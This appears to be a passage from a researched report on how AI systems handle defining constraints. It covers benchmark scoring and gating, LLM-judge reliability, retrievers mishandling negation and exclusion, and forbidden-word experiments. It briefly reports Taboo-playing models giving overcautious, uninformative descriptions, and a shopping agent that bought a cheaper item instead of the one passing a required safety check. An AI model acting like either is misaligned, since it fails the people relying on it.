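The scoring rule may matter less for ranking whole models. In the CFBench results, DeepSeek-R1 comes first under all three rules, and most of the changes further down are neighbours swapping places. A model that is generally good at following constraints tends to do well under any scoring rule. The rule matters much more when choosing between two answers, because one may be strong on everything except the defining constraint.

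### Scoring rules in shopping and health

*MMShopBench*, the test of shopping assistants mentioned earlier, is very strict about mandatory attributes. In its 289 cases, which date from June and July 2026, a product fails if it lacks a mandatory attribute or if its pictures and details don't show whether it has that attribute (a "neutral" result, in the terms used earlier). This rule can reject a product that would have been fine, but it protects shoppers who can't check.

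The best model in the test, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, put a successful product first in 64.7% of cases. The other 35.3% all count as zero, whether the product was the wrong kind or the right kind with one mandatory attribute missing. The score therefore doesn't show how many of the failures were on-topic violations.

Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Commerce World*, mostly use a weighted average instead. Their benchmark puts AI agents in a simulated market and runs a set of checks on each task:

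*S* = Σ *w*ᵢ*c*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

where *c*ᵢ is the result of a check, from 0 to 1, and *w*ᵢ is its weight. In one task, an agent had to buy a product for at most $140 with at least 12 months of warranty, and to put quality first among the products that qualified. Two did: one at $91 with a quality score of 82, and one at $108 with a quality score of 96. Claude Sonnet 5 bought the cheaper one and scored 0.714.

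| Check | Weight | Credit earned |
|---|---|---|
| Product meets the price and warranty limits | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| Agent relaxed its search filters in the right order | 0.286 | 0.286 |
| Agent recorded both candidates | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| Agent followed the quality-first priority | 0.286 | 0 |

A score of 0.714 is probably not too generous for this mistake. The buyer ends up with a working product, within budget and under warranty, so by the residual-use test, the priority on quality doesn't look like the defining constraint.

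The weights are harder to defend. Half of the total credit is for how the agent searched and kept records, and the check on price and warranty is worth less than the check on quality. Suppose an agent failed only the price and warranty check. By this formula it would score 0.786, more than the agent that stayed within the limits and bought the lower-quality product. (In practice, one bad purchase might fail both checks.)

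The same benchmark can also give zero for a serious failure. In another run, an agent chose a cheaper, well-reviewed item over the one that passed a required safety check. The agent had the authority to buy the cheaper item, so the purchase went through, but the evaluator recorded a safety failure and gave no credit.

Ruíz Núñez (2026) proposes a similar rule for health advice in *Evaluating large language model-generated oncology nutrition responses*. People with cancer ask chatbots about fasting, supplements and restrictive diets, and a fluent answer can be dangerous to someone who is already malnourished. Graders would score clinical appropriateness, safety, communication, transparency and robustness separately, and a high score on one could not make up for a low score on another. They would also raise "critical safety flags" for problems serious enough to fail an answer regardless of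 its other scores. Ruíz Núñez presents this as a framework for future testing, so there is no evidence yet on whether graders would raise the flags consistently.

Amazon's gain of zero for wheat bread is also a gate, but it applies to one product at a time and doesn't require a checklist.

### Whether graders notice

A gate works only if the grader notices that the constraint has failed. LLM judges do much of the grading described above, and *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gave an early reason to doubt that they reliably notice. It introduced LLMBar, a test of whether a judge can tell which outputs follow an instruction. Judges' performance varied widely with the model and prompt, and even the best had substantial room for improvement. Lee and colleagues summarize the finding as showing that differences in style can mislead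 judges into favouring an output that follows the instruction less well. Judges could easily make this mistake with an on-topic output that breaks the constraint, because its style is usually fine.

Part of the problem lies in what the judge's prompt asks for. Jiang and colleagues took 100 responses and had three experts decide whether each met all of its constraints. They then put the same cases to GPT-4 in different ways:

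- With a standard prompt for rating overall quality from 0 to 10, counting any score above 5 as a pass, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 67% of the time.
- With a prompt that made it check each constraint, agreement was 79%.
- With a prompt that also showed how the instruction had grown, one constraint at a time, agreement was 88%. The experts agreed with each other 85% of the time.

The comparison puts the quality prompt at a slight disadvantage, since a pass mark of 7 or 8 might have matched the experts better than 5 did. Still, a model can score higher on overall quality while complying with fewer constraints. In the same paper, WizardLM-13B beats GPT-3.5 on a standard measure of response quality, 89.2 to 86.3, but satisfies an average of only 2.2 consecutive levels of added constraints, against 2.9 for GPT-3.5.

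Checking constraints one by one doesn't solve the problem either. Lee and colleagues tested seven models as judges on 141 instructions with 653 constraints. They used a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to write the responses because stronger models tend to do uniformly well on such instructions, which would have left the judges few failures to find. Human annotators labelled each constraint "yes", "partial" or "no", and the judges had to reproduce the labels.

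The most accurate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the human label 85.8% of the time. A judge that always answered "yes" would have scored 85.0%, because the human label was "yes" for 555 of the 653 constraints. Only three of the eleven judge set-ups tested did better than that.

Accuracy is a poor measure here because most constraints are met, so the few broken ones barely affect the total, just as they barely affect a recipe's average score. Macro-F1 is more informative because it gives the three labels ("yes", "partial" and "no") equal weight. A judge that always writes "yes" would get about 0.31, while the top score was 0.637, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning on. So the judges detect failures, but far from reliably. They did best on "yes", worse on "no" and worst on "partial", and most of them marked partly met constraints as "yes" more often than as "partial".

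The judges were also inconsistent. Lee and colleagues ran each judge five times on the same material, with some randomness in its output. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning changed its label at least once on 5.2% of constraints, GPT-5.2 with reasoning on 14.7%, and Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, on 35.4%. Harmless changes to the prompt, such as reordering the constraints, also altered some labels. For several judges, these changes had the most effect on constraints about faithfulness to source material, and for some, also on those about factual correctness. This matters for on-topic violations because some depend on facts, such as whether a recipe contains gluten.

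Checking a constraint with a program, where possible, avoids some of these problems but introduces other errors. Zhou and colleagues describe a prompt that requires an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake". If the model puts the sentence in bold, the formatting symbols prevent an exact match, so the program reports a failure. Their looser version of the check strips out such symbols and also tries removing the first or last line. This version can wrongly pass a response that is too long, because it may count the words only after deleting a line.

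### The case against gating

One objection to gated scores is that they discard information. Recipe A and a lamb stew both get zero, though a developer would want to know that one model nearly succeeded and the other misunderstood the request. On Fan and colleagues' main set of tasks, 861 of 2,000 runs fell short of full credit, but 757 of those passed at least part of some check, which a zero could hide. Such partial successes could help locate a fault and perhaps train better agents, although the researchers did not test their use in training.

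CFBench's scoring also loses information. An answer that meets every primary requirement but only three of five secondary ones comes to exactly 0.8. This isn't above the cut-off, so the answer gets zero, the same as one that breaks a primary requirement. Someone reading the scores therefore can't tell a slightly untidy recipe from one with wheat in it.

This is a good reason not to publish the gated score alone, but a weak reason to do without it, because a grader can record both whether the output meets the defining constraint and how many of all the criteria it meets. Recipe A then scores "fail, 9 of 10" and recipe B scores "pass, 8 of 10". The developer can see that A was close, and the baker still gets B.

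A more serious objection is that someone has to choose the gate. MMShopBench relied on professional annotators who read the whole conversation. An ordinary chatbot request comes with no list of defining constraints, and the Amazon annotators' disagreements over Substitute and Irrelevant suggest that careful people will sometimes choose differently. If the grader wrongly treats "under 300 words" as the defining constraint, recipe B scores zero for being 40 words too long.

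But averaging also requires a judgement about how much each constraint matters. Equal weights treat gluten as no more important than numbered steps, which someone who asked for gluten-free bread wouldn't accept. The weights also depend on how finely the checklist's author splits it. Replacing "numbers its steps" with three separate questions about layout makes layout count for three times as much. A gate at least makes the judgement explicit, so other people can dispute it. Where the purpose of a request is unclear, as with the brown watch under $30, it may be better to report the results for both constraints without treating either as the gate.

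The last objection is that judges can be unreliable. If a judge wrongly decides that recipe B contains gluten, the recipe's average score drops only from 0.8 to 0.7, but its gated score drops to 0. Gating magnifies the effect of mistakes about the defining constraint, which the tests above suggest are common.

Averaging can be worse than a gate even with a perfect judge. Suppose the judge marks everything correctly except that it overlooks the wheat flour in recipe A with probability *e*. Under averaging, A scores 0.9 when the judge notices the wheat and 1.0 when it doesn't. Both beat B's 0.8, so the baker always gets the wheat recipe. Under a gate, A scores 0 when the judge notices the wheat and 1.0 when it doesn't, so the baker gets the wheat recipe only with probability *e*. Even with a bad judge that missed three violations in ten, the gate would cut the number of wrong choices in this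 example by 70%.

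## Search systems that rank by topic

The baker in the last example had two recipes to choose from. In a search system, the retriever determines which recipes the baker sees, and it ranks them by how similar they are to the query. Anything the query excludes is still mentioned in it, so documents about the excluded thing can score well.

Yin and colleagues give the example of a traveller who wants a quiet hotel and no noisy nightlife. A review of Hotel A describes noisy nightlife, while a review of Hotel B mentions quiet back rooms and soundproofing. A standard retriever may rank Hotel A first because its review repeats the query's key terms, even though the traveller wants to avoid the noise it describes.

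For a retriever that counts words, the reason is simple. "Noisy" and "nightlife" are fairly rare words and carry a lot of weight, whereas "no" appears in documents of every kind and carries almost none. An embedding retriever can connect "soundproofing" with "quiet", which helps Hotel B. But it represents each review as a single point, and reviews of similar hotels tend to lie close together whether the rooms are noisy or not. If **a** and **b** are the embeddings of the two reviews and **q** is the embedding of the query, all scaled to length 1, then

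|**q** · **a** − **q** · **b**| ≤ |**a** − **b**| = √(2 − 2 cos(**a**, **b**))

If the two reviews have a cosine of 0.98, their scores can differ by at most 0.2. Hotel B could still come first, since even a tiny difference decides the order. But the constraint has to affect that small difference, which also depends on shared wording.

The most direct test of this explanation comes from audio search. Yoo, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-Embed-Audio*, ran queries such as "male speech without a female voice", then reran them without the exclusion, as "male speech". For each query, they measured how many places the right recording ranked above a similar recording that contained the excluded sound. Adding the exclusion cut the average lead from 55.2 places to 22.5 in their own model, and it also reduced the lead in the three other models they tested.

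The models didn't ignore "without" entirely. When the researchers shuffled the words of the full queries, the average lead in their model fell from 22.5 places to −7.2, so the unwanted recording now tended to come first. Shuffling the queries that had no exclusion made little difference. So the model does pick up the exclusion from the order of the words, but too weakly to cancel the effect of naming the excluded sound. (Language models that write text face a related problem with forbidden words, which the next section covers.)

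### Measuring the error

*NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) was the first test of how modern retrievers handle negation. It has 2,556 pairs of documents that differ in little more than a negation. Each pair comes with two queries, and each query has its answer in only one of the documents. In one pair, both documents say that steel replaced nickel in coins, but one says this happened everywhere "except in the United States and Canada" and the other says it happened there too. One query is about the countries that replaced nickel, and the other is about those that did not.

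A retriever gets credit for a pair only if it ranks the right document first for both queries, so random ordering would score 25%. Most retrievers scored lower, which is possible because a retriever that puts the same document first for both queries gets no credit. No retriever that used one embedding per document scored above 12%, and the embeddings of the two documents in a pair were nearly identical. Three people who each tried ten pairs got all of them right.

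(A basic word-counting method scored 2%, but the test's design guaranteed a low score. The people writing the queries could not use words that appeared in only one of the two documents.)

*ExcluIR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) puts the negation in the query, whereas NevIR puts it mainly in the documents. This makes *ExcluIR* closer to a request for gluten-free bread. One example is a search for science fiction films from 2019 "besides Avengers: Endgame". ChatGPT drafted the queries from pairs of related documents, and 17 workers checked and corrected them, leaving 3,452. The score is the share of queries for which the wanted document ranks above the excluded one, so chance is 50%. BM25, a standard word-matching formula, scored 53.48%. The best retriever in the main comparison scored 68.31%, and the paper gives human performance as 100%.

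ExcluIR illustrates the mechanism with ColBERT, a retriever that compares a query with a document word by word and adds up the best matches. For a query that excluded the band the Decemberists, the word "excluding" matched almost nothing in the unwanted document, but the band's name matched it very strongly. Even after training on exclusion queries, ColBERT stayed just below 60%.

Later systems do better, mostly when they read the query and the documents together. In *Reproducing NevIR*, van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025) repeated the original experiments, got nearly the same scores, and also tested newer systems.

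| Type of system | Best score in the original test | Best score in the 2025 reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| One embedding per document | 11.1% | 39.0% (GritLM-7B) |
| Model that reads the query with each document | 50.6% (MonoT5 3B) | 65.2% (a Jina reranker) |
| Large language model that re-orders a list | Not tested | 77.3% (o3-mini) |

These scores are for models from early 2025 or before, and stronger language models have since replaced o3-mini. But the systems in the bottom two rows can only re-order what a faster retriever has found. OpenAI's larger embedding model, text-embedding-3-large, still scored 22.6% in 2025, slightly below chance.

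Training on negation helps, but much of what the systems learn seems specific to the test. Training on NevIR raised one embedding retriever's score on that test from 11.1% to 50.1%. But van den Elsen and colleagues trained four types of system, and only one, a model that reads the query and each document together, carried its gains from NevIR to ExcluIR and from ExcluIR to NevIR. Training can also damage ordinary search. The same embedding retriever then scored only 0.06 out of 1 on a standard set of web queries. Choosing a point in training that balanced NevIR and the web queries raised the web score to 0.20, while the retriever still scored 48.9% on NevIR.

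Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Under Contradiction*, tested newer embedding models on a much larger scale. They had a language model reverse one claim in each document and leave the rest unchanged. For example, a sentence saying that a child's white blood cell count will return to normal became one saying that it often remains elevated. This produced 63,372 pairs of original and edited documents. The researchers checked which version each retriever scored higher for the original search topic. When the edit changed less than 2% of the text, BM25 scored the original higher in 83.9% of pairs. Two recent embedding models, from Qwen and Jina, did so in 58.1% and 56.3%, close to the 50% expected from random choice.

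In this test, embedding scores barely changed when an edit reversed a claim, with a typical gap of about 0.01 between the two versions. BM25's result doesn't show that it handles negation, because the edit may simply have removed a word that matched the query. The original isn't the "correct" document here either, since the query contains no exclusion. Some of the edits were also imperfect. Two people checked 120 pairs, and one of them found that only 58% of the edited documents no longer supported the original claim.

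These figures don't measure how often real searches go wrong. Weller and colleagues suggest that people may avoid negation in search engines because it has worked badly for them before, so even search logs could understate how often people want to exclude something.

### Scoring the constraint separately

If one score can't represent both topic and constraint, a search system can use two. Yin and colleagues propose a method, CoDeR, that does this. An ordinary embedding model gives each document *d* a topical score *s*ₜ(*q*, *d*) for the query *q*. A second embedding model gives it a compatibility score *s*꜀(*q*, *d*), which should be high only if the document meets the constraint.

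The second model learns from sets of three texts: a query, a document that satisfies it, and a document on the same topic that violates it. Training raises the score of the satisfying document relative to the violating one. Since both are on the topic, the model can't succeed by matching the topic alone. The simpler version of CoDeR drops documents whose compatibility score falls below a threshold, and ranks the rest by

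*f*(*q*, *d*) = α *s*ₜ(*q*, *d*) + (1 − α) *s*꜀(*q*, *d*)

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the topic counts. To see how this works, give the hotel reviews some invented scores. Hotel A gets 0.9 for topic and 0.4 for compatibility, and Hotel B gets 0.7 and 0.8. With α = 1, which is ordinary search, A wins by 0.9 to 0.7. With α = 0.2, the value the researchers used for their constraint tests, B wins by 0.78 to 0.50. B stays ahead as long as α is below two-thirds.

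In the simpler version, the topical model alone picks the candidates, so a suitable hotel that it misses never gets a compatibility score. A second version, CoDeR-Union, pools the candidates that each model retrieves. Because the two models' scores may be on different scales, it replaces each score with 1 divided by the document's rank in the pool.

Yin and colleagues use two measures of failure. V@*k* is the percentage of queries with at least one violating document in the top *k* results, so lower is better. The *first violating rank* is the position of the first such document, or *k* + 1 if there is none, so higher is better.

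They built three small test sets. In one, the documents that satisfy the query and those that violate it differ by an antonym. In another, they differ by a negation. In the third, the query excludes something. The table compares CoDeR-Union with BGE, an ordinary embedding retriever, and with DEO, an earlier method that moves the query's embedding away from the excluded content.

| Test set | V@2, BGE | V@2, DEO | V@2, CoDeR | V@10, CoDeR | First violating rank, CoDeR |
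|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 81.37 | 73.53 | 52.94 | 98.04 | 3.00 |
| Negation | 90.20 | 72.55 | 49.02 | 90.20 | 3.47 |
| Exclusion | 69.61 | 53.85 | 48.08 | 81.73 | 4.37 |

The gains on antonyms and negation are large, but on exclusion the improvement over DEO is six searches out of 104. Even with CoDeR, about half of all searches return a violating document in the top two results, and more than four in five return one in the top ten.

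The top-ten figures probably make the problem look worse than it would be in a large collection. Each test set has only about 300 documents, or three per query, so a retriever soon runs out of other documents on the topic. But the problem also appears on the published ExcluIR test. CoDeR-Union cut V@2 there from BGE's 96.1 to 45.0, yet 65.7% of its top-ten lists still contained the excluded document. CoDeR had an advantage on that test because its training included other ExcluIR queries.

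Yin and colleagues also tested CoDeR with miniLM, a small general-purpose embedding model, in place of its specially trained compatibility model. The results on antonyms were clearly worse, but V@2 on exclusion fell from 48.08 to 33.33, which is better than CoDeR itself. They attribute such results to aggressive reordering that also weakens ordinary search, and ordinary search scores did drop by about three points. Even so, the special training doesn't seem to be what matters most on exclusion.

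### Subtracting the excluded thing

Kim, Myung and Han (2026), in *E-SENS*, leave the retriever as it is and change only the scores. A language model reads the query and writes a short "trap" query for whatever the user wants to avoid. For a search about the location of Friday Harbor Airport that excludes Dayton International Airport, the trap query is "Dayton International Airport". The method then ranks each document by

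*S*(*d*) = *s*(*d*, *q*) − β *s*(*d*, *q*_trap)

so a document loses points for being close to the excluded thing. The penalty weight β controls how many points it loses. The method needs no training and works with embeddings that a company sells only as a service, but it does require a call to a language model for every search.

The researchers tested it on all 3,452 ExcluIR queries with a collection of 90,406 documents. These are the results for text-embedding-3-large:

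| β | Searches with the right document in the top five | Searches with the excluded document in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary search) | 94.0% | 88.6% |
| 0.1 | 94.2% | 81.1% |
| 0.2 | 93.9% | 68.9% |
| 0.3 | 93.9% | 54.4% |

Up to this point, the excluded document appears less often, and searches find the right document almost as often as before. Heavier penalties make searches miss the right document more often. At β = 1, the excluded document appeared in only about 3% of searches (averaged over several list lengths), but the share that found the right document fell to between 78% and 84%, depending on the embedding model.

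The better setting depends on how bad each mistake is. Raising β from 0.3 to 1 loses at most about 16 right documents per 100 searches and removes at least 36 excluded ones, so the heavier penalty is worthwhile if showing an excluded document is more than about half as bad as missing the right one. The lighter penalty makes sense for someone looking for films besides *Avengers: Endgame*, who can skip an unwanted result in a second, while the heavier penalty makes sense for someone trying to avoid an allergen.

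Naming the unwanted thing in a query causes much of the trouble, so one possible fix is to delete the exclusion. Kim and colleagues tried this by searching with a rewritten query that contained only what the user wanted. Violations fell, but the search also found fewer of the right documents, apparently because the rewriting removed useful context.

The penalty also fails when a good document mentions the excluded thing in passing, such as a page about a suitable film that lists an excluded actor. Gluten-free bread could be an especially bad case, because a gluten-free recipe may use the word "gluten" repeatedly while an ordinary wheat recipe may never use it. If the trap query were "gluten", the penalty could push down the recipes the baker wants. "Wheat flour" would be a better trap query, but the language model would need to know where gluten comes from to write it, and the researchers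 instruct it not to use outside knowledge that the query doesn't directly imply. A shop that records which products are gluten-free can avoid the problem by filtering on that field, an approach covered later.

### The right species in the wrong condition

Retrievers can make the same kind of error on queries that exclude nothing. *INQUIRE* (Vendrow, Pantazis and colleagues, 2024) tested image search on five million wildlife photographs, using 250 queries from ecologists and other experts. Many of the queries name a species and a condition, such as "Axanthism in a green frog". Axanthism is a mutation that limits yellow pigment, so the frog looks blue. A model that recognizes "green frog" but not "axanthism" may rank ordinary green frogs above the blue ones, which is worse than random ordering. *Ecologists find computer vision models' blind spots in retrieving wildlife images* (Shipps, 2024)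 reports that a search for redwood trees with fire scars sometimes returned unmarked trees.

In these cases, the species accounts for most of the match score, and the condition adds too little to it. Nothing in the query favors the wrong image.

INQUIRE scores each system by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when matching images come earlier in the list. The best embedding model scored 34.2 on the full collection. As with text, models that examined the query and the image together did better. When GPT-4o reordered the top 100 images from another embedding model, the score rose from 33.3 to 43.7. A perfect reordering would have reached only 65.6, because many of the matching images weren't in the top 100.

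The hardest queries were about life stages, such as "Immature bald eagle" or a cicada shedding its exoskeleton, while queries about surroundings, such as "leopard on a road", were easier. Scientific vocabulary also made queries harder. On a separate re-ordering test, GPT-4o scored 53.3 on queries with technical terms and 60.4 on the rest, while VILA-40B, the next best large multimodal model, scored 38.6 and 54.5.

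These are 2024 models, and their scores combine every kind of mistake, including pictures of the wrong species. A later dataset would separate these mistakes better. *Few Shots Text to Image Retrieval* (2026) takes 97 of the INQUIRE queries and gives each one 50 correct images and 150 incorrect images of the same species, so a model can't find the correct images by recognizing the species alone.

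Results on tests of negation in image search depend heavily on which wrong images the tests include. *Know-Thy-Not* (2026) points out that few pictures in existing tests contain both what the user wants and what the user excludes. A simple correction to the embedding looks nearly perfect on these tests because they include few confusing pictures. The paper introduces a set of 2,690 image pairs in which every search has confusing pictures to reject.

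### When a language model writes from the results

If the retriever passes on only documents about noisy hotels, the language model writing the answer has to recommend one of them, rely on what it learned in training, or report that it found nothing suitable. A document that breaks the constraint therefore looks dangerous near the top of the list, but there is little direct evidence of how often such a document leads to an answer that also breaks the constraint.

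Yin and colleagues tested 20 NevIR questions, using the same language model to write the answers each time. The model answered six questions correctly (30%) with documents from BGE, and eight (40%) and seven (35%) with documents from the two versions of CoDeR. These differences could easily be due to chance. The prompt also told the model to answer from the retrieved passage and output only a short answer, so the output couldn't include a warning that the passage didn't fit the question.

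Abrishamchian and colleagues cite earlier work in which retrievers that covered more of the needed information also led to more complete answers. This supports a general link between retrieval and answers, but completeness is different from keeping a constraint.

The ExcluIR results give some reason to think the violation rates overstate the damage. With ordinary search, text-embedding-3-large put the right document in the top five for 94.0% of queries and the excluded one there for 88.6%, so at least 82.6% of the top-five lists contained both (94.0 + 88.6 − 100). A language model that reads the query and the documents together could pick the right one, and models of that kind did best on NevIR.

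But finding the right document doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Weller and colleagues reproduce a Google result for a search about what to do after a seizure. It listed holding the person down and putting something in their mouth. The list came from a University of Utah page, where these were things not to do.

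## Forbidden words and the pull of the expected answer

A language model can break a constraint even when its context contains no misleading document. In the earlier example of a gluten-free recipe that has reached "500 grams of", the model initially favours wheat flour, which the request rules out. One hypothesis is that on-topic violations occur because training makes the expected answer likely and the instruction doesn't lower its probability enough.

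If that's right, models should fail more often when the expected answer was already more likely. Their errors should also tend towards the usual version of a thing instead of being random.

### One forbidden word

The most detailed test, in *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026), uses 2,500 prompts that each have one obvious one-word answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France or "beans" for "Spill the ___". Rana gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, two versions of each prompt. Both ask for exactly one English word, and one also forbids the expected word. To check that each answer was obvious, Rana kept a prompt only if another language model gave the intended answer without having seen it.

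*Semantic pressure*, or *P*₀, is the probability that the model answers with the expected word when nothing forbids it:

*P*₀ = Σ *P*(*v*) × *P*(end | *v*)

The sum runs over the ways *v* of writing the word, such as "Paris", "paris" and "PARIS". *P*(*v*) is the probability that the model writes that version, and *P*(end | *v*) is the probability that the word ends there, which keeps "Parisian" from counting as "Paris".

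Rana then drew 16 answers to each prompt with the ban in place, which makes 40,000 answers, and counted those that contained the forbidden word. The curve that fits them best is

*p* = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 × *P*₀), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*)

and *p* is the probability of a violation. At *P*₀ = 0.1 the sum in brackets is −2.95 + 0.276 = −2.674, which gives a violation rate of about 6%. At *P*₀ = 0.9 it is −0.466, which gives about 39%.

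| Semantic pressure | Prompts | Measured violations | Curve at the middle of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,004 | 5% | 6% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14% | 11% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21% | 17% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 22% | 27% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 903 | 44% | 39% |

So violations rise with pressure, as the hypothesis predicts. The curve describes averages, though, and single prompts vary widely around it. Even at *P*₀ = 1, where the model would be certain to use the word if the word weren't forbidden, the curve gives a violation rate of only 45%.

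### What happens inside the model

To find out why the same instruction works on some prompts and fails on others with the same pressure, Rana counted a prompt as a failure if the model's most likely answer still contained the forbidden word. There were 624 failures and 1,876 successes.

If *P*₁ is the probability of the expected word with the ban in place, then *P*₀ − *P*₁ is the *suppression*, the amount by which the ban lowers the word's probability. Among prompts with pressure of 0.8 or more, suppression averaged 0.90 in successes and 0.19 in failures. Among those with pressure below 0.2, it averaged 0.02 in successes and −0.41 in failures, so the ban made the word more likely, on average, in those failures. Across the whole set, suppression was 0.63 lower in failures than in successes with similar pressure. Part of this gap follows from the definition of failure, as Rana points out,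 since a prompt counts as a failure only if the word stays likely.

The model processes text in 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. Rana used a technique called the *logit lens*, which converts the model's internal state after each layer into the word probabilities it would give if processing stopped there. Up to layer 21 the expected word has almost no probability, with or without the ban. The split comes in layers 22 to 27. For high-pressure prompts without the ban, failures and successes rise together and end at 0.94 and 0.93. With the ban, failures still end at 0.86 while successes fall to 0.22. (These figures track only the first token of the word, so they don't match the whole-word figures above exactly.)

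Each layer has two parts. *Attention* brings in information from elsewhere in the prompt, and a *feed-forward network* then transforms the result. In the last layers, the feed-forward networks push towards the forbidden word and attention pushes against it. At layer 27, for high-pressure prompts with the ban, the feed-forward push is +12.4 *logits* (the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities) in failures and +9.7 in successes. The attention push is −0.8 in failures and −1.2 in successes. Failures have more push towards the word and less against it, and the feed-forward difference is larger.

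Correlations like these don't show that the late layers cause the outcome, so Rana also tried *activation patching*. This means running the model with the ban but, when it is about to answer, replacing its internal state at one layer with the state from the run without the ban. If the word's probability changes, the replaced state was carrying some of the ban's effect.

- In layers 0 to 17, patching changed almost nothing.
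- In successes, patching the last layer raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.38. Removing the ban's effect there brought the word back.
- In failures, patching layers 20 to 27 lowered the word's probability, by up to 0.15. The ban had left the model leaning further towards the word than it would have without any ban.

The result for failures may not hold for failures as a whole, because the patched sample heavily overrepresents those at low pressure. Rana patched 25 failures from each of the five pressure ranges, but 438 of the 624 failures, or 70%, are in the top range. The ban lowers the word's probability somewhat in that range but raises it in low-pressure failures.

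The model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes. These figures therefore don't support the natural guess that the model fails because it attends to "Paris" in the instruction and overlooks "Do not". The first version of the paper had no figures for successes. Rana has since corrected this and several other errors and rerun every experiment.

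The banned word's probability does differ between failures and successes. The ban raised it in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. In another 40% of failures, the ban lowered it by more than 0.1 but not by enough to prevent the failure, and in the remaining 33% it had little effect.

All of these results come from one small model, and larger ones may behave differently. The task is also unusually harsh, because someone who has to name the capital of France in one word without using "Paris" has no good answer.

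### When there is room to say something else

In the party game Taboo, a player describes a word so that others can guess it, without using five related words printed on the card. For *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had two open models write descriptions for 194 Italian cards. The rules also banned words with the same root as a forbidden one.

The models mostly followed the rules. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, followed them on 91.2% of the cards. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b followed them on 97.4% when it reasoned first and on 72.2% when it didn't. Human participants followed the same rules in 97.5% of descriptions when they had time to think and in 82.1% when they spoke without preparation, though each of the human percentages is based on only about 40 descriptions.

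When the prompt left out the list of forbidden words, only 25% to 34% of the models' descriptions happened to follow the rules, so this result isn't due to the forbidden words having little pull.

One likely reason for the better result is that Taboo allows many valid answers. For example, a 30-word description of a beach doesn't need the words "sand" or "sea". Gemma 3 4B is smaller than the Qwen model and doesn't reason before answering, yet it broke the rules on fewer than one card in ten.

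The other likely reason is that a model can draft a description in its reasoning, notice a forbidden word and change it before answering. With reasoning on, gpt-oss-20b never used a forbidden word exactly as printed, and its few errors were related forms. But the researchers also applied a repetition penalty only in that condition, which lowers the probability of words that have already appeared. In common software the penalty also covers the prompt, which lists the forbidden words, so some of the jump from 72.2% to 97.4% may come from the penalty.

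Outputs that keep the constraint can still fail the task. Human guessers got the target word from only 23% of the descriptions that the models wrote under instruction, compared with 85% of the descriptions that people had carefully written for different cards. Candussio and colleagues attribute the models' low figure to overcautious descriptions with little information in them.

### Instructions that go against a habit

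The expected answer can also be a way of responding. In *Inverse IFEval*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) listed traits shared by the example responses that developers use for instruction tuning, such as being correct, tidy and well formatted. They wrote 1,012 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, that demand the opposite. One type of question requires a deliberately wrong answer. Others ask for code without comments, text with intentional flaws, or advice with no bullet points or paragraph breaks.

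Models that do well on ordinary instructions can do badly on this test. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct ranked fifth on IFEval, the benchmark of checkable constraints described earlier, but near the bottom here. The version of the model that reasons before answering did better overall, though not on everything.

| English questions | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| All eight types | 40.3 | 54.2 |
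| Deliberately wrong answers | 21.9 | 58.4 |
| Unconventional formatting | 21.7 | 57.9 |
| Code without comments | 85.4 | 79.7 |
| Correcting a faulty question | 34.8 | 5.9 |

In the last row, where the question was faulty, the reasoning version almost never corrected it. Perhaps a model that has learned to work hard at a problem is more inclined to solve whatever it is given, but the scores alone can't show that. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026), which compares five Qwen3 models on IFEval with reasoning switched on and off, likewise treats reasoning as shifting errors from one kind of constraint to another.

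Some of these failures were already rare among the best models of 2025. When asked in English for a wrong answer, OpenAI's o3-mini gave one 94% of the time, compared with 31% for GPT-4.1. But no model scored above 66% on correcting faulty questions in English. The newest models with published scores, such as GPT-5 and o3, have since been replaced, so those scores are a poor guide to what the strongest models do now.

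A low score on deliberately wrong answers can have several causes, and *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026), a study of small models, offers a cleaner measure. Its *instruction-following failure rate* counts only the questions that a model gets right under a normal instruction:

IFFR = *P*(still gives the right answer when told to deviate | gives the right answer normally)

Suppose a model normally answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and, when told to do something else, still gives the standard answer to 20 of those 80. Its failure rate is 25%. The 20 questions it normally gets wrong don't count, because they can't be used to test whether it can depart from an answer it would otherwise give.

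Habits also vary between models. *ReFormBench* (2026), a newer test of formatting, therefore collects each model's answer to a question with no format constraint, then uses that answer to choose which formatting to ask the model to change. This follows the same logic as measuring *P*₀ before imposing the ban.

### Famous riddles with the trick removed

A well-known riddle goes: a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, so how is that possible? The horse is called Friday. Now change the last day to Monday. Nothing needs explaining any more, since Friday plus three days is Monday, and a solver who still talks about the horse's name has probably answered the famous riddle instead of the one on the page. The changed word plays the part of the defining constraint here. (The question of whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, which comes up later, differs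 in that its deciding fact goes unstated.)

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, built 30 such pairs and tested nine models on them, ten times each, without extended reasoning. The models averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered versions, while 100 human participants averaged 50.5% on the originals and 80.5% on the altered versions. Of the models' errors on altered riddles, 91% came from looking for a trick. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, found the same weakness in logic puzzles. Models were nearly perfect on 25 well-known puzzles but did significantly worse than people on 149 altered versions.

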